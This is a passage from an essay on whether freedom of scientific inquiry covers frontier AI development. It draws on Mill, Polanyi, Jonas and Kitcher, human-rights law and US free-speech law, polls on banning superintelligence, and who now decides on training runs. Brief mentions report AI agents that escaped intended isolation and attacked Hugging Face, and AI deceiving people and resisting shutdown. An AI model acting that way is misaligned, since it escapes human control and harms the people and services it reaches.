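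Mill did not extend the same freedom to actions. A newspaper may claim that corn dealers starve the poor, he wrote, but someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. He thought the state could ban poisons if people used them only for murder, but because they have innocent uses, he preferred labels and a register of buyers. His reasoning seems to favor inspecting AI developers over prohibiting their work. But a register helps mainly by letting the police trace a poisoner afterwards, and it would be useless against a mistake that killed everyone.

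Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, defended the freedom of scientists in particular. In "The Republic of Science" (1962) he compared them to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle, who would work slowly if a manager gave each of them separate orders, and much faster if each watched the others and looked for the next piece that fitted. He thought no central authority could steer research well, because nobody knows where a discovery will lead. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell for a practical use of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one, though the first atomic explosion was only six months away.

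Polanyi told this story to show that planners cannot foresee what science will be good for, but it also shows that scientists cannot foresee its dangers. His argument applies poorly to the leading AI companies, because people working on a jigsaw can respond to one another only if they can see the pieces already in place, and these companies hide much of their work. The argument supports Ben Goertzel, who wants AI developed in public, more than it supports a company that wants governments to leave it alone.

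### What the law protects

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to the benefits of scientific progress, which supporters of AI could cite on behalf of patients waiting for cures. More than 170 countries have joined the treaty, including China. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

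Article 4 of the covenant lets governments restrict this freedom by law, but only if the restriction is compatible with the nature of the right and its sole purpose is to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the UN committee that interprets the covenant added that governments should take precautions against serious and irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. A law against dangerous training runs could probably meet Article 4's conditions, though a secret order would be harder to justify under them.

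In the United States, the main protection is the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, which covers research papers. A government that tried to classify AI methods, as it classifies the design of nuclear weapons, would have to persuade courts to block publication, which courts rarely do. Nobody yet knows whether a model's weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include protections for speech either way. Free speech protection matters more for releasing a model than for training one, because a company that keeps a model in its own data centre has not communicated anything to anyone.

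### Jonas and Kitcher on limits

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older ethics dealt mostly with people's effects on their neighbours and contemporaries. Technology can now damage the lives of people far in the future, so he proposed a new duty to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". When the stakes are this high and experts disagree, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He thought people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity, even for the chance of a much better world.

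This rule would forbid building superintelligence while experts seriously disagree about whether it would cause human extinction. But the rule might also forbid failing to build superintelligence, if that were the best protection against an engineered plague. Jonas was also unsure that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary. He considered whether a well-meaning autocracy might manage better, which should worry anyone who wants the public to decide.

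Ordinary safety rules lead to a similar conclusion without his absolute ban on gambling. British regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year as about the most an industry may impose on a member of the public. A project with a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction would expose everyone to 100 years of that risk at once.

Philip Kitcher, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), used Mill's reasoning to argue for limits on inquiry. Mill valued freedom because it lets people work out and pursue their own idea of a good life. Kitcher argued that if a line of research is likely to take that chance away from others, the same value counts against doing it. He had in mind studies that claim to find inborn differences in ability between races or sexes, and he thought scientists could have a duty not to pursue them. But he opposed a legal ban because it would make the researchers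 look like martyrs and suggest that the authorities were hiding the truth.

Kitcher's objection to bans has less force against a limit on training runs. Research on race does harm by changing what people believe, so a ban on it is hard to distinguish from censorship. A superintelligence would be dangerous because of what it did, and a government could forbid people to build one and still let them argue that it would be safe.

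### From thinking to building

An activity has a weaker claim to freedom the more it puts other people at risk. The table applies this to AI.

| Activity | Example | Risk to other people | Claim to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Working out on paper how a machine might improve itself | Almost none | Close to absolute |
| Publishing | A paper on a cheaper training method | Depends on what readers do with it | Strong |
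| Experimenting | Testing a small model on an isolated computer | Usually small | Moderate, subject to safety rules |
| Building | Selling a system that acts on the internet | Direct | Weak, as with bridges or medicines |

In AI, the experiment and the product are nearly the same thing. Developers could describe training a frontier model as an experiment, since nobody knows in advance exactly what the model will be able to do, but the training run also produces the weights that the company will later sell. A copy used for research can do as much damage as one that customers use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on a research model, not a product. A drug company, by contrast, can try a new compound on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers, so the danger to people grows in stages.

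Jonas had made a general version of this point in a 1976 essay on scientific freedom. He thought modern science had merged knowing with doing, so researchers who act on the world can't claim all the freedom of people who only think about it.

AI researchers can fairly answer that a model's weights harm nobody while they sit on a disk, and that developers can isolate a model during testing, although OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too. Their stronger answer is that most AI experiments use small models or study existing ones. The largest training runs and the tests that follow them are close to building, but a rule that treated a student's project the same way would restrict far more freedom than the danger justifies.

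Publishing is the hardest case for freedom of inquiry. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he writes that if there were no defence against such a recipe, the only protection might be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. Bill Joy had a similar fear in 2000. If someone found a way to build a superintelligence on a laptop, publishing the method would be almost as dangerous as building the machine.

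Nielsen also describes a difficulty for Mill's ideal of open debate. The most convincing argument that superintelligence could cause extinction would explain in detail how, but the people who fear it most are reluctant to write that explanation in case somebody uses it. The public therefore hears a weaker argument than it otherwise would.

### What Americans tell pollsters

If the largest training runs have no special claim to freedom, somebody still has to decide whether to allow them. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, released it in October 2025 alongside a poll. The institute therefore had an interest in the poll's result. The polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*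 (2025) gives the wording and the answers. The firm described "superhuman AI" as far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, but also that many researchers thought such AI might come within weeks of AI that matched human experts.

Thirty percent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent thought developers should build it only after confirming that they could make it safe and control it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) called the public's preference for independent oversight "a clear mandate".

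Some of the answers are less clear. Respondents could support several approaches at once, and many did. Almost two thirds wanted an immediate pause, but even more supported regulating AI like ordinary software. Among people who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation had the most support. Twenty-three percent of all respondents called the possible extinction of humanity a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably misread the question.

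Pollsters asked similar questions in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a new survey by Bryson Gillette. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no bill or campaign to promote, published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full set of answers on pace, and 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the sample size.

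| Pollster | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 30% never; 34% only once safe; 16% as normal business or faster |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Should Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
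| Quinnipiac, 2026 | 1,202 adults | What should American companies do about powerful AI? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate its safety; 47% slow down; 14% keep the same pace; 5% speed up |

Support for a halt is much lower when people can choose to slow down instead. This may be partly because the questions cover different subjects, since someone could want to slow AI in general and also ban superintelligence. But the options offered clearly affect the answers too. In a survey described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57 percent wanted to ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did if the alternative came with safeguards. The institute campaigns for AI laws.

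Questions about extinction also produce very different figures, so a campaigner could quote whichever suited the cause. Quinnipiac found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But only 33 percent called the risk high in an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.

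Despite these differences, few people want AI development to speed up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. American opinion is therefore closer to Amodei's pacing than to a general halt, although a ban limited to superintelligence is also popular when pollsters ask about it directly.

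Americans agree less about who should be in charge. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, international scientific organisations were the top choice to make decisions about superhuman AI, closely followed by national regulators, while technology companies came fourth. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52 percent wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15 percent preferred the states, and 33 percent weren't sure.

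### "Strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban until scientists agree and the public accepts the risk. In a press release, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity "if this is OK", but that the institute had. The institute had asked 2,000 people, all in one country. The United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, have about 21 percent of the world's population, so nearly four in five of the people it would endanger if uncontrolled live elsewhere.

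The Statement gives no rule for counting public opinion across countries. If every country had to agree, one government could keep the ban in place forever. If only the world total counted, a few populous countries could outvote everyone else. Pollsters would also struggle to measure opinion in countries where people are afraid to criticise the government. Jonas would add that surveys leave out future generations, who have the most to lose.

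How much support counts as "strong" matters too. Even if scientists proved superhuman AI safe, support could not rise above 70 percent unless some of the 30 percent who rejected it outright in 2025 changed their minds. Support of 70 percent would narrowly meet a two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one.

Kitcher would object to using a poll. He called setting the research agenda by adding up people's existing preferences "vulgar democracy." He wanted the agenda to reflect the choices that citizens with different outlooks would make after learning from experts and listening to one another. A citizens' assembly comes closer to this. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge to study its abortion law before the country voted on it in 2018. An assembly on superintelligence would have to bring together people from rival states who speak different languages.

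It is hard to predict what better-informed people would choose. In the 2025 survey, 79 percent of those who scored well on a test about AI called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48 percent of those who scored badly. But the test marked people correct for believing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who were already worried would tend to score higher. Respondents who described themselves as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development. An assembly's conclusion could depend heavily on which experts taught it.

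A vote in a legislature would be easier to recognise than public buy-in, and voters can remove the legislators who cast it. But it would settle the matter for only one country.

### Who decides now

Company executives and their boards make most of the decisions about training more capable models, and boards are a weak check on executives. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, whose charter put humanity's interests ahead of investors', dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes.

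President Trump has a better claim to speak for Americans than any company board, since they elected him. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence" and would not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams. But he was using "superintelligence" as a new name for all AI, so his promise was probably about AI in general. He wants government documents to adopt the name because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. If officials adopt it, a law to ban superintelligence will be harder to explain to voters.

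Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" but said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, as Xinhua reports in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He had recently asked his social media followers to choose "superior", "extreme" or "supreme" intelligence as a new name for AI, Kovac (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. In October, 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

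His administration has also intervened in the release of new models. In June an executive order set up what it called a voluntary review, in which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. The same month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest frontier model, Fable, for several weeks, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes from these two cases that developers now need approval in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, likewise calls the system de facto licensing.

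The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so nobody outside the process can say exactly what the rules are. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes this as government by executive discretion, which bypasses ordinary rulemaking. An American agency normally has to publish a draft rule and consider the public's comments, and companies can then challenge the final rule in court.

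Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers. These risks don't justify hiding which models the system covers, what standard they must meet or how a company can appeal. Without this information, the public cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. People who want strict licensing have as much reason to object to this secrecy as people who want no licensing.

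António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants governments to decide together. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked them to develop within a year a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI's risks, with "independent and credible oversight", as The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. The closing call was more modest, asking countries to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

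He said that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that the UN was not equipped for this. A global framework would at least give a voice to countries without frontier developers. But the UN represents governments, many of them unelected, and it cannot compel the United States or China to stop a training run.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", and concluded that governments had to legislate. President Macron of France proposed putting pressure on companies by requiring them to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they could access markets. That would give more influence to countries with many customers than to small ones such as Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people.
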